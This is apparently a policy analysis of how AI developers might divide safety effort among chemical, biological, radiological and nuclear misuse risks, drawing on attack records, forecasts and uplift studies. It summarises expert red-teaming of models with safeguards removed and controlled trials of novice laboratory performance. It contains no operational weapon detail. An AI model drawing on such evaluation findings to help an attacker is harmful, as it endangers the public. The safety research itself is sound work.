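That overlap also contradicts the assumption that each unit of effort reduces the risk from only one weapon type. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses a government that can either guard individual sites or pay for border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations that protect all of them. An AI developer has similar options. Vetting accounts or protecting a model's weights from theft makes misuse harder whatever weapon the attacker wants.

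The weight of a fully shared safeguard is the sum of all four weights, so the case for shared work is stronger when no one weapon type dominates. Under the first figures, biology makes up 1,000 of the total of 1,006, so sharing adds very little. Under the second, biology makes up 10 of 16.25. For equal spending, a shared safeguard is then the better choice if it is more than about 62% as effective against each weapon type as a specialised biological safeguard is against biology.

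Powell also considers threats that are partly deliberate and partly natural, such as bioterrorism and new diseases. The weight w leaves out the benefit of disease surveillance against ordinary epidemics. That is reasonable for a developer, but a funder cares about both attacks and natural outbreaks, so it should add that benefit.

### Attackers who switch

The rule treats the four probabilities as fixed, but attackers can react to defences. Economists have studied the consequences.

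In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) modelled a defender who divides resources between targets and an attacker who sees the result and then picks one. Bier (2005), in an earlier report on the same model, notes that the "targets" can equally be types of attack, such as nuclear and biological attacks on one city. The attacker multiplies each option's value to him by its chance of success and chooses the option with the highest result. The defender knows the chances of success but can only guess how much the attacker values each option. Strengthening the defence against one attack therefore makes that attack less likely to succeed and the other more likely to happen.

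One result is that, past a certain point, further defence of a less important target does more harm than good, because it pushes attackers towards a more important one. As an invented example, suppose that an attempted chemical attack kills 5 people on average, counting the many attempts that fail, and an attempted biological attack kills 1,000. If chemical safeguards turn away 200 attackers and one of them switches to biology, the switch cancels the whole benefit.

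If biological safeguards instead push an attacker into chemistry, 995 of those 1,000 expected deaths are avoided. Bier remarks that occasional small or moderate attacks may even be a sign that a defence is working. Attacker substitution is therefore a reason to secure the most destructive route first and to keep work on less destructive routes from getting ahead.

Bier cites research that found substitution in past terrorism, but her model makes switching weapons easier than it would usually be for attackers choosing among nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Someone with chemistry training and a supply of precursors can't quickly become a virologist. Her model fits a well-funded group that is still choosing a weapon much better than it fits a lone individual who already has one in mind. AI might make switching easier, since an AI system that teaches one subject well usually teaches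 others well too.

Attackers can switch to another company's model more easily than to another weapon. Bier finds that when each target has its own defender, the defenders together spend more than a central planner would, because each counts diverting an attacker to another target as a success. She suggests that tighter security at the US Postal Service may have moved some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. An AI company that strengthens its chemical safeguards may likewise divert some attackers to a competitor, in which case its own estimate of t will be too high from society's point of view.

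Mathematical assumptions matter as much here as they did for start-up costs. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared random and strategic threats, assuming that each dollar achieves as much as the last. They found that the best policy was to concentrate money on the sites where it had the most impact if the threat was random, but to spread it to limit damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker was intelligent. Neither policy matched the common practice of dividing money proportionally. The proportional rule derived above assumes both logarithmic returns and attackers who don't change their plans in response to defensive spending, so a planner who doubts either assumption should treat its percentages as a starting point.

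Developers also publish their priorities, so an attacker can see which weapons have no threshold. In the basic version of Bier's model, openness helps a defender whose allocation is sound, because it steers attackers towards less damaging options. A defender who has left something valuable exposed might prefer secrecy. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who knows more about its weak points than the attacker does, and who faces a dilemma because the attacker sees the defender's spending before acting. Public thresholds help hold companies to account, and that benefit probably outweighs the possible harm, but a company should at least check that it can tolerate the gaps it reveals.

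### Paying to find out

The two death tolls in the example differ by a factor of 100, and real estimates can easily be that far apart. A planner who thinks both equally likely should use their average, 505,000. The best share for biology is then 98.8%, almost the same as if the higher figure were certain. An average over such a wide range mostly reflects the top end, so the result depends heavily on the probability the planner gives to the worst outcomes.

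Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong answer because, as MacAskill and colleagues warn, the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by either 0.01% or 0.19%, and that an attack kills either 100,000 or 1,900,000 people, each with even odds. The averages are still 0.1% and 1,000,000, which multiply to 1,000. If the high values go together, because a more capable model makes attacks both likelier and deadlier, the true weight is 1,810. If the likelier attacks are the smaller ones, it is 190.

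With this much uncertainty, a planner may do better to pay for research before committing the rest of the money. The benefit depends on how close the decision is. Suppose spending is at the present levels in the table, a few units are spare, and a study would settle which of the two death tolls is right. If the two are equally likely, a planner without the study would put the spare units into biology, for an average value of 5.6 each. Knowing the answer first would raise that to 6.1, so the study is worth at most about 7% of the spare money.

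Now suppose that the higher death toll has only a 5% chance of being right. Without the study, the planner puts the units into chemistry, where each is worth 1. With the study, the planner chooses chemistry 95% of the time and biology the other 5%, when it is worth 11, so the average value rises to 1.5. The study is therefore worth up to a third of the money. The planner is less uncertain about the death toll here than in the first case but closer to changing the allocation, so the information is worth more.

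These figures are upper limits, because no real study would settle such a question completely. But other organisations can also use a published result. Information about attackers may be especially valuable, and Bier cites a suggestion that gathering intelligence can sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks.

Coefficient Giving investigates problems in stages. Staff start with a shallow investigation, reading background material and interviewing experts. If the problem looks promising, they do a longer review, sometimes with exploratory grants. The organisation launches a fund and hires someone to run it only after that review. An AI developer unsure about radiological risk could similarly pay for a few weeks of an expert's time before deciding whether to create a post.

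### Minimum coverage

One option is to guarantee every weapon type a minimum share, even if the calculation gives it less. The next table tests two such minimums on the invented figures, with biology receiving whatever is left. It expresses the loss from each minimum as the cut to an ideally divided budget that would do equal damage.

| Division of the budget | Loss if a biological attack kills 1,000,000 | Loss if it kills 10,000 |
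|---|---|---|
| No minimum (biology 99.4%) | 0% | 73% |
| At least 1% for each weapon type | 2% | 59% |
| At least 5% for each weapon type | 13% | 30% |

The percentages overstate the value of a minimum as insurance, because there is about 60 times as much harm to prevent in the first case as in the second. In expected deaths, the 5% minimum is better than none only if the lower death toll is at least nine times as likely as the higher one. For the 1% minimum, the lower toll must be nearly three times as likely.

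The better arguments for minimum coverage concern factors the formula omits. Estimates of AI's contribution go out of date with each new model, and a team with nobody who understands radiological sources might not notice when the radiological estimate should change. Recruiting and clearing a nuclear specialist also takes time, so a company that waits for an alarm before it starts could be without one for months. Defenders also don't know what attackers want or can obtain. Bier observes that nobody would recommend spending the entire US security budget on smallpox, however devastating an attack might be, because the attackers may have no access to the virus or may fear an epidemic in their own communities.

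Her work also contains the best warning against guaranteed shares. In her model, the defender should sometimes leave a target undefended, especially when money is tight and the targets differ greatly in value. She contrasts this with the counterterrorism grants that the US Congress distributed after 2001, under a formula that guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total. This divided 40% of the money equally, regardless of risk. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained that the county had received equipment it wouldn't use, and that Seattle needed the equipment more.

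Four weapon types are easier to cover than fifty states, but a percentage of the budget is still the wrong way to set a minimum for each. It grows with the budget even when there is no more work to do, and in a small team it may not pay for even one person. A better minimum is the cost of a specific task, such as having someone qualified test each new model for radiological and nuclear uplift and report any change.

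## How much weight the worst outcomes should get

In the invented budget above, the next unit of effort should go to biology only if a biological attack would kill at least 90,000 people on average. No non-state group has come close to killing that many people with a biological weapon. The case for putting biology first therefore rests on attacks that nobody has yet carried out, and a planner has to decide how much to trust it.

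### Why contagion dominates expected deaths

A contagious disease, unlike a chemical or a dirty bomb, can keep spreading after its release. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want evaluators of AI models trained on biological data to look first for abilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent capable of starting a pandemic. Toxins and non-transmissible pathogens could also harm large groups, but the paper calls these "self-limited". Pannu and colleagues admit that this priority departs from traditional biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common, less serious risks.

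This argument favors work on contagious agents, which are only part of biological risk. Anthrax and ricin (a plant toxin) barely spread from person to person, if at all, so on this argument they belong with nerve agents such as sarin.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give the severity argument a mathematical form. Casualties from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they take that factor to be about three, so the probability that an attack kills more than x people is

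1 / √x

An attack that kills more than 1,000 people is then about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person, but more than 1,000 times as deadly. Large attacks therefore contribute more to the expected death toll than small ones.

The formula has no finite average unless something limits the size of an attack. If no attack can kill more than M people, the expected toll is 2√M − 1. That is about 60 deaths per attack if the limit is 1,000, about 2,000 if it is a million, and about 141,000 if it is 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 5 billion deaths for an attack that might lead to extinction. With that limit, attacks that kill fewer than a million people account for less than 1% of expected deaths.

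The power law alone doesn't give biological attacks more weight than chemical ones, because it describes both together. They differ in M, the maximum death toll, which is fairly low for a chemical attack but might be in the billions for a contagious disease. Nobody has data from near that maximum, so the result depends on extrapolating the power law far beyond the attacks it was fitted to.

Some evidence from war suggests that contagion works this way. In figures Millett and Snyder-Beattie collected on Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns, the average attack caused 330 casualties, but one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

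They also set out the sceptic's case. To threaten humanity as a whole, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. Deadlier diseases also tend to spread less. They accept that natural evolution is therefore unlikely to produce the worst combination of traits, but they worry that biotechnology might.

### What attackers have done so far

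*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counted 565 events involving non-state attackers between 1990 and 2020. Some events involved more than one type of weapon, so they appear in more than one row below.

| Weapon type | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
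| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On this record, chemical risk should come first by a wide margin. Chemical events caused 98% of the deaths and killed an average of 2.2 people each, compared with 0.15 for biological events.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both chemical and biological weapons. Its sarin attacks injured about 500 people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 5,500 in Tokyo in 1995, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a medical paper that reviews earlier attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the cult sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction. Its attempts to spread anthrax failed, according to *Anthrax revisited*.

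In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* lists 22 cases, half of them from inhaling the bacteria, and five people died. Deaths are a poor measure of what the letters cost, however. According to Tin and colleagues, the US biodefence budget was nearly 11 times as large thirteen years later.

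The database is a reasonable guide to what attackers have managed with the means they had, but it has weaknesses as a guide to severity. It includes plots and threats as well as attacks, which lowers the average severity. It also leaves out attacks by states, such as the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons, so it understates the harm chemicals have done.

More seriously for the argument about contagion, the database contains hardly any contagious agents. Ricin, botulinum toxin and anthrax make up about two-thirds of the biological entries, and in another quarter the agent is unknown. The low death toll is good evidence that toxins and anthrax have been less dangerous than chemicals in terrorists' hands. It is very weak evidence about pandemics, because a rare event can easily be missing from a short record. An attack with a 1% chance each year would be absent from 31 years of data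 about 73% of the time.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts can cover events that have never happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament covered three risks of human origin: AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Both groups thought biology was the least likely to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

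A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% from nuclear weapons, 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural pathogens. The pathogen estimates come from a separate survey, because the organisers worried that discussing the question in the main tournament might spread dangerous ideas.

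These forecasts weaken the case for prioritizing biological risk over nuclear risk, but not over chemical risk. A 0.8% chance that engineered disease kills a tenth of humanity by the end of the century comes to roughly 80,000 expected deaths a year. The chemical attacks in the database killed about 31 people a year. Even if the forecast probability were a thousand times too high, engineered disease would still account for more expected deaths than chemical attacks.

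Nobody can check the estimates for 2100, though, and skill at short-term prediction may not carry over to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* treats the link between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question, which forecasts that can be checked by 2030 should help to answer. The tournament also closed in October 2022, before any of today's AI models existed. Its figures are estimates of the severity and likelihood of the whole risk, including what states might do, and don't separate out the part that AI adds.

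### How a harm cut-off decides the order

Many planners avoid estimating the tail by setting a minimum level of harm and concentrating on risks that could exceed it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

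The American state laws use a much lower figure. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires that the model materially contribute to the harm, for example by giving expert-level help with making or releasing one of the four weapon types. The law excludes information that is already public in much the same form.

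The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two figures. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier drafts in both states set higher casualty thresholds. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that required more than 100 casualties, and an earlier New York State Senate text required at least 100.

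OpenAI's threshold is therefore at least 40 times as high as the laws' for casualties and at least 200 times as high for monetary damage. The next table compares real and imagined attacks with both thresholds, based only on the size of the harm.

| Attack | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin in Tokyo, 1995: 5,500 injured | Passes | Only if thousands of the injuries were grave |
| Mustard gas rockets in Kirkuk, Iraq, 2016: 1,500 injured | Very probably passes | Fails |
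| Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, 1984: 751 ill | Passes if more than 50 illnesses were serious | Fails |
| Anthrax letters, 2001: 22 cases | Fails on casualties; might pass on property damage | Fails |
| Dirty bomb that makes a business district unusable | Could pass on property damage alone | Fails unless the economic damage is enormous |
| Sabotage of a nuclear power plant with a large release | Passes | Could pass, most easily on economic damage |
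| Release of a large industrial stock of toxic chemicals beside a city | Passes | Passes if it kills or gravely injures thousands |
| Engineered pandemic | Passes | Passes |

The legislators' change from 100 casualties to 50 makes no difference here, because none of the four real attacks harmed between 50 and 100 people. OpenAI's higher figure of "thousands" makes a large difference, because even the database's 965 chemical deaths combined don't reach it.

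A high cut-off thus determines much of the ranking before anyone has estimated a probability. Suppose AI led to ten extra chemical attacks a year, each with 400 deaths. A rule that ignores attacks with fewer than 2,000 deaths would count none of those 4,000 deaths. The same rule would count a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a pandemic that killed a million people, although its expected toll is only 1,000 deaths a year. OpenAI's definition doesn't require the thousands of victims to come from one attack, so the company could add the chemical deaths together. The policy would be better if it explicitly allowed this.

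The low cut-off in the laws has the opposite weakness, because it covers both a repeat of the Tokyo attack and the end of civilisation, and gives a developer no reason to spend more on preventing one than the other. A cut-off is useful for deciding which risks to estimate, but it shouldn't replace the estimate. If it does, a small change in expected harm can move a whole weapon type in or out of the budget.

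### Hersman and Nelson's case for rebalancing

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that people working on AI misuse have focused too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" who starts a pandemic. They are glad that companies take pandemics seriously, but say that terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread get far less scrutiny. Such attacks are more probable and could still kill many people and devastate communities.

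Hersman and Nelson also doubt that tests for pandemic viruses can stand in for tests for other threats, since the technical steps differ. Some companies publish results on whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but not on whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. Hersman and Nelson suspect that companies have retreated from wider commitments partly because the companies lack the classified information to fulfil them.

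Their most original point is that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", so a company that watches only for the worst case could miss the early warning signs. AI might also help such a person get round export controls and hide the evidence. As a remedy, they propose partnerships in which staff with the right clearances combine governments' secret intelligence with companies' data on suspicious users.

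One objection to favoring the more probable risk is that expected deaths also depend on how many people an attack would kill. If AI doubled the rate of deaths in the chemical record, it would add about 31 deaths a year. AI would add as many expected deaths by adding one chance in 32,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that killed a million people.

That is a small addition by available estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, starting from a 2015 analysis of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens, put the yearly chance of a resulting pandemic at 0.016% to 0.8%, with accidents and deliberate misuse contributing about equally. To match a doubling of chemical deaths, AI would have to raise the chance of a pandemic from deliberate misuse by about 40% at the bottom of that range and by less than 1% at the top. The range is wide and rests on several guesses, but a planner would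 have to assume a risk well below it before frequent chemical attacks outweighed the rare biological one.

The number of chemical attacks has also been falling. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found a peak of 32 incidents in 2016 and three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. They don't know why, so the fall may not last.

Expected deaths do not answer every point in Hersman and Nelson's article, though. The severity argument gives no reason to focus on lone individuals. A state programme or a well-funded group is more likely to have the skill to produce a pandemic agent, so a planner worried about the worst case should study them too. Anthropic's policy already had a threshold for help to state programmes when the article appeared, so the focus on lone terrorists was less complete than Hersman and Nelson imply.

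The point about rehearsals is also an argument from expected deaths. If one chemical plotter in 10,000 would otherwise go on to kill a million people with a disease, stopping a plotter early saves 100 lives on average, about 45 times the average toll of a recorded chemical event. There is no good estimate of the real proportion, and Hersman and Nelson give no example of a group that moved from chemistry to biology. Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in 1993, before it released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. Its case does show that one group may pursue both, which is enough to make a chemical inquiry worth following up. The best response is to monitor suspicious accounts across all the weapon types, which costs much less than giving chemistry an equal share of the specialists.

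### Nuclear weapons, risk aversion and survival

Nuclear weapons pass every cut-off, and the tournament's forecasters thought them more likely than disease to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic give them a low priority because the nuclear danger lies mainly in weapons that states already have, not because it is less severe. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), states have about 12,241 nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States hold over 90% of them. The main danger the report describes is escalation, for example when a cyber operation or a drone strike on nuclear forces leads a government to misread its opponent's intentions.

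A chatbot that refuses questions about bomb design does nothing to prevent a war between nuclear powers. It might slightly hinder a terrorist building a crude device, but such a device would do far less damage than that war. Multiplying the death toll of a nuclear war by the chance that AI helps a terrorist build a bomb would combine two different scenarios. The forecasters' 4% is therefore a weak reason for an AI developer to hire more nuclear evaluators, but a good reason for funders and governments to support hotlines and advance notification of military operations, both of which the Global Challenges Foundation recommends.

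The analysis so far treats one attack that kills a million people as being as bad as a thousand attacks that each kill a thousand. A risk-averse planner thinks the single attack is worse, perhaps because it could also cause hospitals and governments to collapse. A simple way to express this is to square the number of deaths before multiplying by the probability.

In the invented example where a biological attack kills 10,000 people, the best split of effort was 62% for biological risk, 31% for chemical and 6% for nuclear. Squaring the deaths, which gives the worst outcomes more weight, changes the split to about 49% each for biological and nuclear risk and 1% for chemical. Risk aversion therefore favors whichever weapon has the largest possible death toll, which may not be a biological one.

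Some decision-makers are instead averse to the risk that their own work will prevent nothing. They will lean towards chemical risk, because chemical attacks are frequent enough for a safeguard to have a fair chance of stopping one. That is understandable in an institute that has to justify its budget every year, but it puts the institute's record ahead of reducing deaths.

Concern for human survival changes the allocation most. Chemical weapons, dirty bombs, toxins and anthrax could hardly cause extinction, so they get almost no weight. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of the yearly chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity is 1.6 in 100 million. With the 7 billion people alive when they wrote, that means about 110 expected deaths a year, more than three times the recorded chemical deaths per year. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the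 figure many times larger.

That estimate assumes that one pandemic in 10,000 would threaten humanity's existence, a figure its authors call "somewhat arbitrary". They also cite an informal survey from a 2008 conference, which gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Averaged per year, that is more than 10,000 times the lowest estimate. A planner who cares mainly about humanity's survival can confidently rank contagious disease above chemical weapons. Ranking disease against nuclear weapons is harder because both threaten future generations, so the order depends on how much AI adds to each risk.

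## What AI adds for each weapon type

The calculation needs an estimate of how much AI raises the yearly chance of a successful attack, and the evidence is very uneven. In biology, 153 novices took part in an eight-week laboratory trial, about half using AI models and the rest using only the internet. In chemistry, Anthropic has relied on a few experts, who disagreed sharply about one of its recent models. Tests of what AI adds to nuclear risk are even harder for a company to run, because the most informative ones would use secrets that most of its staff are not allowed to see.

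### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest way to measure what AI adds is a knowledge test. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists answering questions in their own speciality scored 22.1%, which serves as the baseline. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to the system card (the test results released with each model) that Anthropic published in September 2026. A high score doesn't show that a novice could get the same answers from the model or put them into practice, or that the novice couldn't have found them elsewhere. Anthropic plans to drop a related test, in which models design DNA fragments, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

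In expert red-teaming, specialists use a model with its safeguards removed to plan a catastrophic attack, then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 requires insights that few experts could provide. There is no control group, so experts compare the model with their own idea of what textbooks and a web search would have offered. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, several evaluators concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may miss errors outside their own field.

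Controlled trials are better evidence, because they compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. The comparison group can usually use the internet but not AI tools. This design measures what AI in general adds, which is what a government or funder wants to know. Any one company's model adds less if an attacker could use a competitor's instead. Most of these trials end with a written plan, and even laboratory trials leave out obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

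Forecasting is the only method that directly gives a yearly probability of attack. Forecasters estimate the risk with and without some AI ability, and the estimate without it is the baseline. They can consider everything, including materials and motives, but nobody can check their answers for years.

### Biology on paper

AI helps people write better plans. In trials of its Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the score was 1.7 times the internet-only score. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically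 significant difference between AI and the internet.

The ratio of 2.5 compares scores on a rubric, which may not correspond to chances of success, and every participant with Opus 4 still made critical mistakes. Because nobody can score above 100%, a control group score of 25% limits the ratio to 4. The result was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its level of concern, but Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

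In a harder trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write a complete laboratory protocol for recreating a known virus. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these on average and wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol contained two of the mistakes, so none of the protocols would have worked.

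The groups were too small for fine comparisons between models. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the earlier group had four days instead of three.

Expert ratings suggest progress has been slow since then. Anthropic reports that the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2, and that those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model no higher. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward, which is a particular problem for novices.

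### Biology in the laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

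Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, with no instructions beyond the goal of each one and no help from staff. The tasks used a harmless virus to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

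Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference far too small to be evidence of an effect. More people succeeded at growing cells with AI (68.8%) than without it (55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The low success rates made the trial much less informative than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds as statistically significant. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

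Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than an outcome fixed in advance. Other results also favored the AI group. A larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

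The 1.4 figure applies to single tasks. Making a weapon requires many steps in a row, and small gains at each could multiply. If a project had five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of finishing would rise more than fivefold. The trial found no such gain for the core sequence, but with only nine successes in total it could hardly have measured one. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models have appeared since the study and novices' ability to get help from them will probably change.

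### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sceptics argue that nobody learns laboratory work from text alone. A novice doesn't learn from a written protocol how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile, and may not notice mistakes. If lack of hands-on skill is the main barrier, a chatbot adds little, however good its answers about virology are.

The laboratory trial gives this argument some support. Models that had beaten experts on written tests made little difference to whether participants finished. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them something that text did not. The AI group believed less strongly in the eighth week than in the second that AI was helping. Hong and colleagues could check whether heavier AI use went with success only for growing cells, the one task with enough successes, and found that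 people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed.

But details of the trial also weaken the sceptics' case. Growing cells is a classic example of a skill learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. Participants found assembling DNA much harder, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for it. The problem was partly a lack of knowledge, and later models may make fewer such errors. So we can't tell from the trial how much of the remaining barrier is manual skill.

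An earlier pilot study by Anthropic found no uplift either, but all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks. The company took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. That would mean biological risk in general is higher than they think, but it is weak evidence of risk from AI. If novices can learn a technique from videos, AI adds little to their chances of success at that step, and safeguards on AI models do little to stop them there.

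The tacit-knowledge objection is strongest against claims about what AI could add for untrained individuals. It applies much less to teams of experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills.

### From uplift to expected deaths

The calculation weights each weapon type by the change in the yearly chance of an attack, so a 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory tasks can't be used directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

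The rise of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, close to the invented weight of 1,000 for biology in the example above. Models now score far above the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that part of the condition no longer looks remote, although a top team is harder to match than an average expert.

The forecasters also considered scenarios with safeguards. On the median expert's figures, safeguards on AI models could at best lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.3%, because the remaining 0.3% does not depend on AI. Measures outside the models, such as screening DNA orders, could also reduce that 0.3%.

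The 1.5% figure may be too high. Before the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters in a separate survey predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks, but AI made no clear difference to the success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of how likely a large outbreak is after seeing the results.

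They also predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If the chance rises linearly with uplift, a 1.4-fold uplift would raise it by about 10%. Applied to the earlier baseline of 0.3%, that adds about 30 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people. This estimate is very crude, and it is low partly because 100,000 deaths is the minimum for an epidemic to count.

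*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a much higher figure. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps significantly with operational planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

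Hong and colleagues did not find an increase of 10 percentage points, but their trial doesn't quite rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. Those tasks were also simpler than a real project.

The spread from 30 to 10,000 deaths greatly affects how a budget should be split. Suppose that AI doubled the recorded toll of chemical terrorism, adding about 31 deaths a year, and that work on the two risks were equally tractable. Biology should then get about half of the effort spent on the two on the lowest estimate, 97% on the middle one and more than 99% on the highest. The evidence for putting biology first is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage, and the case for chemistry depends on AI uplift that researchers have measured much less than uplift for biological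 weapons.

### Chemistry

Anthropic's evidence on chemical uplift is mainly expert opinion. Two specialists in chemical weapons defence tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that their findings mirrored those of the biology panel, which had more than a dozen members. The company did no dedicated chemical red-teaming for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. It ran no human tests for biology either, because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than a model it had already assessed. It did run five automated tests for biology, but none for chemistry.

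Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the company's scale, while a third gave it a 0. The median rating from the biology experts was 2. The model may therefore be more useful for chemical weapons than for biological ones, or it may be almost useless for chemical weapons. Three ratings are too few to tell which when they differ this much. The experts may have worked on different scenarios or asked better or worse questions, so an average of their scores would be misleading.

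OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for chemistry. If the two higher ratings are right, that indicator may understate chemical uplift. Recruiting another dozen chemists would cost far less than an eight-week laboratory trial and would at least show whether the 0 was unusual.

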